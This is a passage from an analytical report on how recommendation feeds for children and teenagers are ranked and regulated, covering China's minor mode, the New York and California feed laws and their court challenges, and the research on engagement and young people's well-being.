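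The phone counts total time across all apps, so a child can't get more time by switching between them. A 2023 Chinese draft proposed daily limits of 40 minutes for children under 8, an hour for those aged 8 to 15 and two hours for 16- and 17-year-olds, with most services off from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. (Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Proposes to Limit Children's Smartphone Time*). The final guideline recommends a daily total for each age group, and parents can change it.

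Each app also recommends material by age from a selected pool. For children under three, the guideline recommends audio, to reduce screen time. For children aged three to eight, it favours material for "enlightenment and interest cultivation" (Jiang, 2024, *Regulator issues guideline to create a safer online world for minors*). The regulator sets the aims, while the platforms select the items. Parents decide whether to use the mode.

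Many families don't use minor protection mode. In a 2025 survey of Chinese minors, 23.9% said they always or often used it, while 48.3% had never used it or didn't know about it. *Development Positioning, Existing Problems, and Innovation Pathways of the Minor Protection Mode* (Fang, Wu and Yang, 2026) attributes this partly to dull content. Minors' most common online activities are watching short videos and playing games, but the mode's content pools consist largely of popular science and lessons. Some platforms improve their pools only during school holidays, and companies have little reason to invest in the mode because they earn little from it.

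The survey doesn't show how much dullness matters, since some of the 48.3% had never heard of the mode. But the objection is serious, because children can get round the mode with a guest login, a second account or a borrowed phone. A 12-year-old bored by science lessons who borrows her father's phone gets a feed ranked for a grown man, which could be worse for her than an ordinary teenager's feed. A livelier pool that did each child half as much good would do more good overall if more than twice as many children used it. *From Restriction to Regulation* (Liu, 2025) also reports doubts about how well the mode works and criticises its reliance on restrictions.

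Fang and colleagues would like AI to personalise the mode by learning what a child enjoys and gradually leading her from entertainment towards science, culture and making things herself. This might make the mode less dull, but it would also give whoever sets the aims much more power to change what children like.

### Whose values

In China, the government sets many of those aims. The National Radio and Television Administration's *Provisions on the Administration of Programmes for Minors* (2019), which also cover online programmes, make fostering "core socialist values" the fundamental task. The same rules are meant to prevent commercialisation and excessive entertainment, which many parents elsewhere would like their own governments to do. The South China Morning Post reported that Shanghai's regulator asked for more "positive energy" content, an official term for uplifting and politically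 acceptable material, in a pilot version of the mode.

A ranking system that can demote prank videos can demote criticism of the government just as easily. Children may not notice, because they don't see what the system leaves out. The risk is greater for older children. Officials who choose a 4-year-old's songs do her little harm, but they could do a great deal to a 15-year-old who is trying to understand her country's history.

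Companies' choices also reflect contested values. YouTube's principles included "diversity, equity, and inclusion" when it introduced them in 2021, according to SoyaCincau's *Here's what else YouTube is doing to protect kids on its platform* (2021). The current list has no heading by that name, though it still favours videos that show a range of people and backgrounds. Parents will disagree about which wording they prefer, but a company can change what it promotes to millions of children without asking the children or their parents.

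An engagement-ranked feed promotes values too, such as buying more toys, so platforms can't stay neutral by just giving children what they watch, as defenders of engagement might suggest. It is better to choose aims that people with different politics can share. Nearly all parents want their children to read well and get enough sleep, and hardly any want a counting video with the numbers in the wrong order. Far fewer agree on what makes someone a good citizen, so a platform has much less justification for building one view of it into everyone's ranking.

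### Who should choose the aims

Companies will have some say in these aims, because they know what their systems can measure. In March 2025 YouTube and nearly 20 children's media companies set up an initiative to promote high-quality content for young people. The members include Moonbug, which owns the popular cartoon *Cocomelon* (Tubefilter, 2025). These companies know how to make videos that children enjoy, but they also stand to gain from a definition of quality that their own programmes meet.

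Gómez and colleagues include companies and policymakers among the stakeholders, alongside children, parents and educators. Their evaluation framework is useful for checking claims of success because evaluators have to specify which part of the system they tested, whose interests they considered, how long they followed the children and what method they used. It doesn't determine whose aims should take priority.

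| | YouTube's 45% figure | The learning-app experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the system | The whole app, along with changes by creators | The first three recommendations |
| Whose interests | Mostly the company's idea of quality | Mostly the company's interest in engagement |
| Period | From the change in ranking to an unstated date | About seven weeks |
| Method | Comparison of viewing over time | Random assignment |

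The learning-app experiment used the better method, but neither result shows whether children, parents or teachers got what they wanted from the system, or what happened to the children later.

The right person to choose an aim probably depends on the aim. Teachers know what a 7-year-old is ready to learn next, and parents know when she has to be in bed. The child knows best what she finds funny. A sensible feed could combine a teacher's reading goals with a parent's time limit and leave a good part of that time for whatever she likes. By 16 she should choose most of the aims herself, including whether she wants any lessons.

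Parents can also set an aim without understanding the whole ranking formula, if the aim is simple enough. In November 2026, Pinterest began letting them limit the amount of AI-generated content in a teenager's recommendations (Abdullahi, 2026, *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See*). Parents can understand and check this setting much more easily than they could a slider for "quality".

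Children rarely get that much influence. Fang and colleagues use Roger Hart's ladder of participation, which runs from adults manipulating children, on the first rung, to children starting projects and sharing the decisions with adults, on the eighth. They place China's minors' mode at the fourth or fifth rung, where adults inform or consult children but make the decisions themselves. They recommend surveys and focus groups for each age, and seats for minors when platforms and regulators write and review the rules.

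*Challenging Social Media Threats using Collective Well-Being-aware Recommendation Algorithms* (Ognibene, Wilkens and colleagues, 2021) proposes that students, educators and experts together define what a good online community is for teenagers at school. A recommender would then optimise a measure of that instead of engagement, using estimates of what students post, what they see and whom they connect with. Someone would still have to weigh one student's freedom to speak against another's distress, and the researchers want teachers to arbitrate such conflicts. They have tested parts of the system but not whether the whole system makes students better off.

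In a school project, adolescents made 168 drawings of their ideal social media. The students wanted control over their privacy and security, and openness about conflicts of interest in the social media business. Neither is among YouTube's quality principles for teenagers, which cover only the content of videos.

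## The case against personalised feeds for minors

A platform that ranks by survey answers or quality scores usually still learns from what each child does. Some campaigners and legislators don't trust companies to run such a system for minors, whatever its stated objective. They want platforms to stop ranking by a minor's behaviour, or to do it only if a parent agrees. New York has passed one such law and California two, and by December 2026 technology companies or their trade group had challenged all three in federal court.

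These laws regulate the data a feed uses but not the objective it is optimised for. A company that uses information about a teenager to rank videos by what she would value on reflection faces the same restriction as one that uses it to rank them by watch time.

### Why a better objective might not help

The first reason for distrust is that platforms make money from engagement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)*, an analysis of one of the bills, describes the incentive as "more engagement means more ad sales means more profits". A new ranking formula doesn't remove that incentive. Suppose a law made platforms rank teenagers' feeds by predicted survey answers. A company could test 50 changes a year, each in two versions with equal survey scores, and always keep the version that adds 0.5% to viewing. Viewing would rise by 28% in a year, and the company would still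 be obeying the law.

Limits on content have a similar problem. In 2018 Zuckerberg wrote that wherever Facebook draws the line on what it allows, posts get more engagement as they approach the line, even from people who say afterwards that they didn't like them. Moehring and colleagues, who quote this, blame the design of the ranking rather than human nature, which means a company could fix the problem if it wanted to.

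Behavioural data matters because it shows the company what keeps each child watching. Suppose there are ten kinds of video, and each child finds one of them very hard to stop watching. She will watch that kind for an hour and any other for ten minutes. A feed that learns from behaviour can show each child the kind she finds hardest to stop watching, so they all watch for an hour. A feed that has to show everyone the same kind holds a tenth of them for an hour and the rest for ten minutes, an average of 15 minutes. Without behavioural data, the company still wants viewing time as much as before but has lost its best way of getting it.

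The ability to personalise a feed can also be used to find the videos that would do each child the most good. A feed that can't find one 14-year-old's weakness for dieting videos also can't find the videos that would help another 14-year-old who has a rare illness. Opponents of personalised feeds have to believe that companies would use this ability mostly to find children's weaknesses, or that the harm would outweigh the help.

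Opponents of personalised feeds for minors also point out that outsiders can't see what objective a feed is optimised for. Published weights soon go out of date, as Twitter's did, and a company that includes survey answers in its ranking can give them too little weight to matter. Outsiders can more easily test whether a feed responds to behaviour. An investigator can open two accounts with the same stated age, linger on dieting videos with one and football videos with the other, and see whether the feeds diverge. Kaplan and colleagues did something similar on TikTok with simulated phones, without the company's help.

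This argument has a gap, because a feed can maximise engagement without being personalised. A platform could show every 13-year-old the videos that 13-year-olds watch longest on average. In the Spanish learning app, listing the most popular games kept children engaged for longer than personalising did. The app had few games to choose from, so the result may not hold for a platform with billions of videos, but it is a reason not to assume that children will find a non-personalised feed easy to stop watching.

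### What the three laws restrict

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, passed in 2024 and covers everyone under 18. It defines an "addictive feed" as any feed of user-generated or user-shared media that a service selects or prioritises using information associated with the user or her device, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The definition doesn't mention addiction or engagement. A platform needs verifiable parental consent before it gives a minor such a feed. Even with consent, it must limit her to an hour of it a day unless the parent changes the setting.

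The exemptions show what legislators think is safe. A platform may respond to a search, show media from a creator the user has expressly requested, and deliver private messages. It may also play the next item in a creator's existing sequence, as long as it doesn't start automatically. A 12-year-old could therefore search for drawing tutorials and follow the people who make them. A feed that picked tutorials for her because she had finished similar ones would need her parent's consent. A feed ranked by predictions of her survey answers would also need consent, because those predictions use information about her too.

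New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, also from 2024, uses a similar definition and the same age limit. It also requires separate consent for notifications about these feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Under the attorney general's guidance, feeds built from accounts a person follows can fall outside the restriction, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026).

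The state's final rules, published in July 2026, define which services the law covers. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* explains that the law applies if monthly users spend at least 20% of their time on the restricted kind of feed, measured over any six-month period. If the users of a messaging app average ten hours a month on it, including an hour and fifty minutes in its video tab, the share is about 18% and the law does not apply. Another fifteen minutes in the tab would bring the app under the law. Regulators need the company's own usage data to determine whether the law covers an app, so the rule is harder to enforce than its supporters suggest.

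California's AB 1709, signed in September 2026, is stricter but covers only users under 16. It bans personalised feeds and autoplay for them, and parents can't lift the ban. An earlier version would have barred under-16s from having accounts on these platforms. The final law lets them keep accounts without the banned features, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* that platforms that break the law could be fined up to $50,000 for each affected child.

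| | New York SAFE for Kids Act | California SB 976 | California AB 1709 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Under 18 | Under 18 | Under 16 |
| What is restricted | Personalised feeds, night notifications | Personalised feeds | Personalised feeds, autoplay |
| Can a parent allow it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start of the feed rules | 25 January 2027 | Enforceable now, with age checks from 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
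| Litigation in December 2026 | One suit, filed 23 November | Injunction refused, appeal pending | Three suits, filed 4 November |

Requiring parental consent for personalised feeds and banning them reflect different views of what parents can do. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1709, he said that parents "can't compete with the algorithms", according to CalMatters. If he is right, a consent form doesn't help much, because parents who sign it know no more about how the feed is ranked than they did before. Google argues in its lawsuit that the ban takes a decision away from families. A consent rule leaves that decision to them, but it treats well-designed and reckless personalised feeds alike.

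### Whether a personalised feed is speech

The main legal objection to these laws is that they violate the free speech rights of both platforms and children under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. A newspaper exercises its freedom of speech when it chooses which articles to print, including those by outsiders, and the companies say they do the same when they arrange other people's posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects the content-moderation choices in Facebook's main feed and on YouTube's homepage. Children also have their own right to receive lawful speech.

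In a footnote to *Moody*, the Court said it was not dealing with algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", an omission that became very important for children's feeds. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and YouTube, had by then begun a series of suits against state social media laws. In its challenge to SB 976, it asked the courts to strike down the feed rules for every platform at once. A district judge refused, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed in September 2025. The appeals judges described a spectrum, from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' "revealed preferences to them". A court would need to know how a particular feed worked to place it on that spectrum.

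Google, Meta and TikTok then sued separately, each describing its own system. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law. The companies had argued that their feeds convey messages such as "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that an algorithm that predicts what will keep a user watching expresses no view about the content, and called the result "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, he gave the example of a platform that recommends cat videos because it expects the user to watch, not because its board thinks cats are good. He considered removing videos about self-harm different because it involves a moral judgement.

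The companies also argued that their employees make expressive decisions when they build these systems, such as choosing engagement as the objective. Davila wasn't persuaded. The argument is also awkward for the companies because their executives had spent the year telling juries that time and clicks matter only as signs of value to the user. The more closely a feed follows the preferences users reveal through their behaviour, the harder it is for a company to claim that the feed expresses its own opinions.

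In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026), Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, says he thinks the ruling is wrong and asks why a choice should need moral weight to count as editorial. A sports editor who leads with football because readers like it is surely still editing. Calvert adds that real feeds combine the platform's standards about what deserves promotion with its predictions about the user. This is true of most large platforms, but it helps the companies less than it might seem, because SB 976 restricts selection only when it uses information about the user. YouTube could still apply the same quality principles to every minor.

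The objection based on the child's own right to receive information is harder to answer. Calvert complains that minors can no longer "efficiently" receive lawful material they want to see. Supporters of the law can reply that every video is still there for anyone who searches, which seems enough for a child who wants more football. But a gay 15-year-old in a small town may not know what to search for, and under a consent rule he would have to ask his parents for the feed that could help him, even if they disapprove of gay people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, claims more broadly in *Request for veto* (2026), its letter about AB 1709, that a stripped-down service heavily burdens young people's right to information and public debate.

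Restricting feeds for minors also affects adults, because platforms must find out which users are minors. New York will require proof that a user is at least 18 before a platform provides a feed that is restricted for minors without a parent's consent. Platforms must offer at least one way to prove age without a government identity document. The rules limit what companies can do with the data, but also require them to keep some records of age checks, including the user's age status, for at least five years. NetChoice argues that this burdens adults who only want to keep the feed they have.

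### Where the cases stand

SB 976 has gone furthest. Later in August, Davila also refused to suspend the feed rules while the companies appealed, because they hadn't shown that complying would cause irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). Meta told the appeals court that without quick relief it would have to "fundamentally transform its services" (MediaPost, *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions*, 2026). California filed its brief in October, and the Ninth Circuit has not yet ruled.

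The three suits against AB 1709 began on 4 November. They add a claim under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Meta says Section 230 also prevents states from punishing a platform for how it displays those posts. Meta's complaint requests an injunction, but the company didn't file a separate motion for one at the time, even though AB 1709 was only eight weeks from taking effect. Rijo points out that many of the limits Meta offers as better alternatives come from its August settlement with California and other states, which also lets parents require a non-personalised feed.

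NetChoice sued New York on 23 November in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. That court doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, so courts could uphold similar definitions in one state and strike them down in another. The Supreme Court would then have a strong reason to take up the question it left open in a footnote.

None of these rulings decides whether personalised feeds are good for children. Even if Davila is right that a feed is a mirror, the law could still make teenagers worse off. It's also possible that feeds count as protected speech and do a good deal of harm.

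### A false choice

Moehring and colleagues share the legislators' worries about engagement but reject their remedy. They describe choosing between today's feeds and chronological or non-personalised ones as "a false choice", because companies could build many other kinds of personalised feed, including ones designed for long-term user value.

A chronological feed is also biased, since it favours whoever posts most. Suppose a teenager follows 20 friends who post once a day and two brands that post 20 times each. The brands supply 40 of the 60 daily posts, so two-thirds of her feed is advertising of a sort. If she sees only the latest 30 posts, she will probably miss half of what her friends posted. A ranked feed could correct this by showing fewer posts from the brands if she skips them. Capping the number of posts from any one account would solve much of the problem without using her behaviour.

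Some platforms also can't replace a personalised feed with one built from followed accounts, because they don't let users follow accounts. On short-video apps that do, many users rely on recommendations and may follow few people, so a chronological feed could run out in minutes, which some parents would welcome. TikTok argues in its suit against AB 1709 that it would have to redesign what it offers younger users.

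Moehring and colleagues' most important objection is that none of the three laws rewards a company for finding a better objective. A company that proved its personalised feed helped 14-year-olds would still have to withdraw it under AB 1709. Under the other two laws, it would need the same consent as a company that had never checked whether its feed helped them. Moehring and colleagues would also impose non-personalised feeds on minors, but only until a platform knows enough about what has long-term value for them.

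People who distrust the companies will see this exception as the weak point, because someone has to decide when a company knows enough, and the company will have most of the data and the most to gain. A flat rule avoids that dispute but gives up some good feeds. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many good feeds companies would build. Their record of leaving protective features switched off when these threatened engagement gives reason to doubt they would build many.

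In *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided* (2026), Calvert objects more broadly to AB 1709, calling the law "deeply flawed on many levels" and urging the courts to block it. His point about efficiency is practical as well as constitutional. A 15-year-old who has to search for each video works harder to find the same things, and may find worse ones if she is bad at searching. The effort might also be an advantage, since having to choose the next video gives a child a chance to stop.

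### What happened when adults lost the algorithm

The largest published test of chronological feeds took place during the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues ran it with Meta and reported it in 2023 in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They recruited more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all consenting adults. For three months, a randomly chosen group on each platform saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking.

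The participants were already heavy users. On Facebook, those with the usual ranking spent 73% more time than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological group spent about a fifth less time than the group with the usual ranking. On Instagram the figures were 107% and 84%, or about a ninth less time for the chronological group. Among participants whose phones the researchers could track, Instagram users with the chronological feed spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

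On Facebook, the chronological feed cut the share of uncivil posts by nearly half but raised the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. It also increased political content on both platforms. Despite these changes, the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation or the other main attitudes they measured.

Later work on adults matches earlier findings on use but not on politics. In an experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed raised engagement and shifted political opinions. The Twitter audit suggests that users lose little they care about when the algorithm is removed, and the Bluesky trial supports Moehring and colleagues' claim that chronological order isn't the only alternative to it.

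### How much of this applies to minors

Removing engagement ranking would probably reduce the time minors spend on a platform too. The ranking selects whatever holds people's attention, and there is no reason to think a 14-year-old would stay longer without it. The size of the reduction is much less certain. Meta projected internally that Instagram users would spend an average of 46 minutes a day on the app in 2026. A cut of a ninth would be about five minutes a day, which few parents would notice.

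However, the effect on today's teenagers could be much larger, because feeds have changed. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram feeds still consisted largely of posts from friends and followed accounts, so the experiment mostly changed the order of those posts. A teenager's feed now contains many short videos from strangers. Removing behavioural ranking would change which videos she sees as well as when she sees them, and no experiment on the 2020 feeds could measure that.

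The results on content are harder to transfer to children. Parents of a 13-year-old girl are more likely to worry about dieting videos, self-harm and messages from strangers than about untrustworthy political news. A feed limited to accounts she follows wouldn't introduce her to a stranger's dieting videos, but it would show her everything posted by any dieting accounts she already followed. The adult experiment did not estimate either effect, and its main outcomes were political attitudes rather than sleep or body image.

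The 2020 experiment also involved scattered individuals, whose friends kept their usual feeds and went on posting as before, whereas a law would cover a whole school. If every 14-year-old in a class lost personalised recommendations at once, they might move to another app together, or they might all spend less time online and miss out on less because their friends were online less too. Creators would also respond, perhaps by posting more often to stay near the top. Switching to TikTok and YouTube, as participants did in 2020, would be harder if the law covered those platforms too, though some children would still get round the age checks.

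The new laws could provide better evidence than any of these adult trials. If AB 1709 takes effect in January 2027, researchers could compare Californians just under 16 with those just over 16, before and after the change. Older teenagers whose parents don't consent will also lose personalised feeds under SB 976, so the comparison would be most informative where many parents consent.

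## What the evidence on children shows

Whether engagement diverges from children's welfare is a separate question from whether their use of social media harms them, but people often cite evidence on one as if it settled the other. Engagement could be a poor guide to welfare even if social media did not cause depression in children. A 12-year-old who watches an hour of videos and wishes she hadn't has lost an hour, even if she scores no worse on a psychiatric questionnaire. Long hours online could also harm children who are glad of every video they watch, by cutting into their sleep.

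To show directly that what engages children can differ from what benefits them, a study has to measure engagement and benefit separately. Most available studies measure only one.

### What YouTube recommends after a child's search

Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children*, examined what YouTube recommends to someone who searches for things that children aged 6 to 11 like. In January 2022 they entered 12 popular terms, including Minecraft, Roblox and MrBeast, on a new laptop with a new router, without logging in, so that no earlier viewing could affect the results. For each term they played the first video, took a screenshot of the 12 recommendations that appeared when it ended, and chose one of the 12 at random to play next. After 20 rounds per term they had 2,880 thumbnails, the still images that advertise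 a video, and trained students coded each one for six features.

| Feature of the thumbnail | Mildly present | Clearly present |
|---|---|---|
| Drama and intrigue | 55.8% | 35.8% |
| Visual loudness, such as glaring colours and huge letters | 46.9% | 32.2% |
| Lavish excess, such as piles of money or toys | 29.9% | 14.8% |
| Creepy, bizarre or disturbing images | 29.2% | 15.3% |
| Violence, peril and pranks | 30.9% | 9.7% |
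| Gender stereotypes, including sexualised bodies | 13.4% | 4.8% |

The study's headline figure for violence, peril and pranks, about 41% of thumbnails, combines mild and clear cases. Most were mild, and the category includes lava, which is hard to avoid in Minecraft. Clear cases made up about one thumbnail in ten.

As Radesky and colleagues clicked further into the recommendations, visual loudness rose slightly, gender stereotypes became rarer, and the other four problematic features showed no trend. The researchers had expected problematic features to become more common. They think the lack of a general increase may be because they clicked at random, whereas a child who likes horror will pick the scariest thumbnail each time.

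The study shows that YouTube was recommending a lot of attention-grabbing material to anyone who searched as a child might. It can't show how much of this was due to the ranking, because it doesn't compare the recommendations with YouTube's whole stock of Roblox videos. If nine in ten of those videos have dramatic thumbnails, random recommendations would look much the same. No child took part, and the coders didn't watch the videos.

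For *Dangerous by Design*, the nonprofit Tech Transparency Project set up YouTube accounts simulating two nine-year-old boys who liked video games. The accounts were identical except that one clicked on the videos YouTube recommended and the other ignored them, according to The Star's *YouTube's recommendations send violent and graphic gun videos to 9-year-olds, study finds* (2023). In a month, the account that followed the recommendations received 382 different videos about firearms, and the other received 34, Youth Today reported. Accounts posing as 14-year-olds got similar results. This is good evidence that YouTube's system responded to the clicks, but a handful of accounts that click on whatever is recommended are a poor model of a real boy, who might lose interest in guns.

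Earlier research on unsafe videos suggests how both results could be right. *Systematic review*, a survey of work on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, describes mixed findings on children. One study it covers found that recommendations rarely led from a safe video to an unsafe one, but often led from one unsafe video to another. If, for example, 1% of the recommendations after a safe video were unsafe, and 90% of those after an unsafe one, a child who started with a safe video and watched ten would see nothing unsafe about nine times out of ten. But if she did reach an unsafe video, she would see ten in a row on average. A researcher who sampled many short sessions would therefore find few problems, even though a few children saw long runs of unsafe videos.

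Studies of what real children watched found less extreme results than studies using simulated accounts, but the results are still concerning. *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* cites a 2025 analysis by Bonus and colleagues, which found that only a third of the videos had any educational content, most of it shallow, and that three-quarters of the children had seen at least one video with problematic content.

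### Preschoolers who had made a plan

*Coco's Videos*, by Hiniker, Heung and colleagues, reports the experiment that Gómez and colleagues summarised in their review. The children said beforehand what they meant to do, so their engagement can be compared with their own intentions. Hiniker's team gave tablets to 24 families with a child aged three to five. A cartoon character called Coco asked the child how long to watch for and what to do afterwards, such as reading or playing outside, and the child then built a playlist that fitted the time.

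When the playlist ended, Coco announced that it was time for the chosen activity. What else appeared on the screen changed from week to week:

- In the neutral week, the child could press a button to make another playlist.
- In the autoplay week, the button was there too, and videos recommended by YouTube began playing in a small window.
- In the lock-out week, the app stopped responding for three minutes.

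Every family had all three versions, in varying order, so the researchers could compare each child with herself.

With autoplay, children kept using the tablet for longer after the playlist ended than in either of the other weeks, although the difference from the neutral week was only just statistically significant. They answered Coco 16% of the time, compared with 40% when no videos were playing. They were also less likely to stop on their own, and parents had to step in more often. Afterwards, 71% of the parents surveyed preferred the app without autoplay, and the rest had no preference.

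A platform that maximised viewing time would have kept the autoplay window, although it made it harder for the children to keep to their own plans. So for these families autoplay raised engagement but reduced welfare, at least if keeping to a plan is good for a four-year-old. Skelton would doubt that so young a child has much authority over what is good for her. Still, a plan to go outside after two cartoons is a more considered choice than watching a third because it has started.

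The sample was small and better off than average, and most of the children were three years old. Hiniker and colleagues also varied autoplay rather than ranking, so the result supports a change to the player, which a company could make without changing its value model. The result doesn't support hard limits either, since the lock-out didn't significantly reduce viewing compared with the neutral week, and one parent complained that the child left the app and opened YouTube.

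### Meta's research on teenagers

Some of the most useful data on teenagers come from inside Meta. The First Judicial District Court in New Mexico quotes an August 2022 presentation called "Late Night Use", which estimated that 18.3% of the teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that late-night use was probably displacing sleep for 7.4%.

Meta inferred these figures from behaviour and, as Docherty and Biega warn, a company can see that someone was online at 2 a.m. but not why. Some of the 74 may have been awake anyway. Still, the figures show that when a teenager watches reels until two, Meta's researchers treat the session as a sign of a problem, while its ranking system counts it as evidence of good recommendations.

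The June 2023 presentation that described teen ranking as "especially driven by engagement terms" also stated that teenagers have "worse integrity experiences than adults", where "integrity" is the company's word for the problem of harmful content and conduct. Another slide reported that the youngest users felt most often that the app interfered with their lives. The group whose ranking depended most on engagement therefore also had the worst experiences, as critics of engagement would predict. But teenagers might have had worse experiences under any ranking, because they have less self-control and are more likely to have school in the morning.

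In a later study, conducted during the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then compared the answers with a sample of what each teenager had seen over three months, which they reviewed by hand. Reuters revealed the study in October 2025 in *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens*, and Deccan Chronicle carried the longer version of the story.

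| Share of what they saw | 223 who often felt bad about their bodies | The other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Posts close to eating-disorder content | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All potentially sensitive posts | 27% | 13.6% |

The posts in the top row focused on particular body parts, judged people's body types or touched on disordered eating, but they didn't break Instagram's rules. A teenager who scrolls past 200 posts a day would see about 21 of these if she were in the unhappy group and about 7 if she weren't.

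Meta's researchers wrote that they couldn't establish the direction of causation. The posts may have made teenagers unhappy with their bodies, or teenagers who were already unhappy may have searched for such posts or lingered on them, and the ranking may then have shown them more. Jenny Radesky, who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust. She thinks the feed is largely responsible, since much of what people see on social media comes from the feed rather than from searches.

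If the second explanation is right, Instagram didn't start the problem, but engagement would still be a poor objective. A girl who feels bad about her body can't look away from pictures of thinner girls, so the system shows her more of them. Her engagement would be a poor guide to what is good for her even if the posts did her only slight harm, or simply no good. The study didn't measure how much the 223 engaged with the posts, so it makes this explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

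The study also bears on the proposal to keep engagement as the objective and cap the harms. Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch posts that break its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive posts that its researchers thought might not suit teenagers, so a cap on the rate measured by those tools would have restrained almost nothing. Meta had only recently begun building a detector for this material, and it told Reuters that since July 2025 it had halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers see on Instagram.

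Teenagers describe both kinds of engagement. In interviews for *Social Media Intervention Research 2026*, a study commissioned by DSIT, the British government's technology department, one 15-year-old said that a session was enjoyable while it lasted but left a feeling of having "wasted my time". This is almost exactly the conflict between selves that Kleinberg and colleagues model. A 14-year-old described going on TikTok when upset and watching funny videos, which helped, but that session might look identical to the 15-year-old's in the data.

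### Time, content and ranking

Research on harm mostly asks how long minors spend on social media. A change of ranking objective would affect that, but it would also affect what they see, and the two effects can be written separately:

$$\Delta W\approx b_T\,\Delta T+b_C\,\Delta C$$

Here Δ*W* is the change in a teenager's well-being, Δ*T* the change in her time on the platform, and Δ*C* the change in the share of her feed that is harmful. The coefficient *b_T* is the effect of an extra hour on her well-being, and *b_C* is the effect of a larger harmful share. A study of hours estimates *b_T*, while a study like Meta's is an attempt to estimate *b_C*. Neither measures how much a new objective would change *T* or *C*.

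The 2020 experiment on adults suggests that removing the ranked feed would reduce a user's time on Instagram by about five minutes a day. If an extra hour a day lowered a teenager's well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, spending five fewer minutes would raise it by less than 0.01. Any noticeable benefit from the new objective would therefore have to come from better content. This means that an estimate of how much hours matter doesn't settle whether engagement ranking is harmful. Ranking could do harm through content even if hours matter little, and if they matter a great deal, messaging and boredom also contribute to them.

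### The estimate of one in ten

Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science, estimated in evidence to the New Mexico court that one in ten of the state's children aged 11 to 17 has at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children make up 21% of those with any concern, which implies that nearly half of all children that age have one, so the category is broad. Ward also attributed 26% of cases of depressive symptoms and 20% of cases of anxiety symptoms to social media, along with 40% of cases of disordered eating among middle-school pupils.

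Epidemiologists use the term "attributable fraction" for the share of cases that would not have occurred if heavy users had the same rate as everyone else. For example, suppose half of a group of 1,000 teenagers are heavy users. If 30% of the heavy users and 20% of the rest have symptoms of depression, there are 250 cases. If the heavy users' rate were also 20%, there would be 200. The difference is 50 cases, so the attributable fraction is a fifth.

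The subtraction assumes that heavy use produced the whole gap. If half of the gap exists because unhappy teenagers spend more time on their phones, only 25 cases are attributable to heavy use, and if all of it does, none are. Ward used a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils, together with published studies, and adjusted for the other influences the survey had recorded. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether heavy use or unhappiness came first, and Ward couldn't adjust for influences it didn't record.

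State figures from the same year show how much Ward's estimate depends on his choice of comparison. High-school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less often. That ratio alone could produce an attributable fraction of 26% only if nearly every student were in the heavier-use group. Ward must have either also counted the effects of lighter use or used larger effects from elsewhere.

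*Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, by researchers in Bradford, England, found that pupils aged 12 to 15 reported spending an average of nearly three and a half hours a day on social media. It estimates that a three-hour daily limit could prevent up to 13 cases of clinical-level anxiety and depression per school if the link with mental health is causal. It adds that only trials can establish whether it is.

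The psychologist Jean Twenge told the New Mexico court that social media is "a substantial contributing factor" in depression, anxiety, self-harm and sleep problems among the young. She relied on trends over time, on studies that follow the same teenagers, and on experiments in which people cut down on social media. The trends are real, and in New Mexico major depressive episodes among young people more than doubled in the decade to 2022–23. But other things that changed over the same period could also explain them. A report on social media by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which Meta put in evidence, notes that people have also blamed gun violence, climate change, parental attitudes, poverty and isolation for the decline in teenagers' mental health.

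Meta called three experts who said that the research doesn't definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. One was Laurence Steinberg, whose work on self-control is among the best support for giving minors extra protection. The judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. That evidence included testimony from Kimothi Cain, a child psychiatrist whose clinic found that social media played a significant role in about 30% of its patients' conditions. The judge also noted that none of Meta's three experts regularly treats patients, but that has little bearing on whether they read the studies correctly.

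Part of this disagreement is about the standard of proof. The judge had to decide, on the balance of the evidence, whether Meta's platforms contributed significantly to a problem, whereas scientists usually want to rule out rival explanations before accepting a causal claim. He also wrote that even without the percentages, he would have thought anxiety, depression and lost sleep a highly probable result of Meta's practices. His finding shows that a careful reader can be persuaded, but it adds no new data. Ward's one in ten is best read as what the harm would be if the associations were causal.

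### The same teenagers a year later

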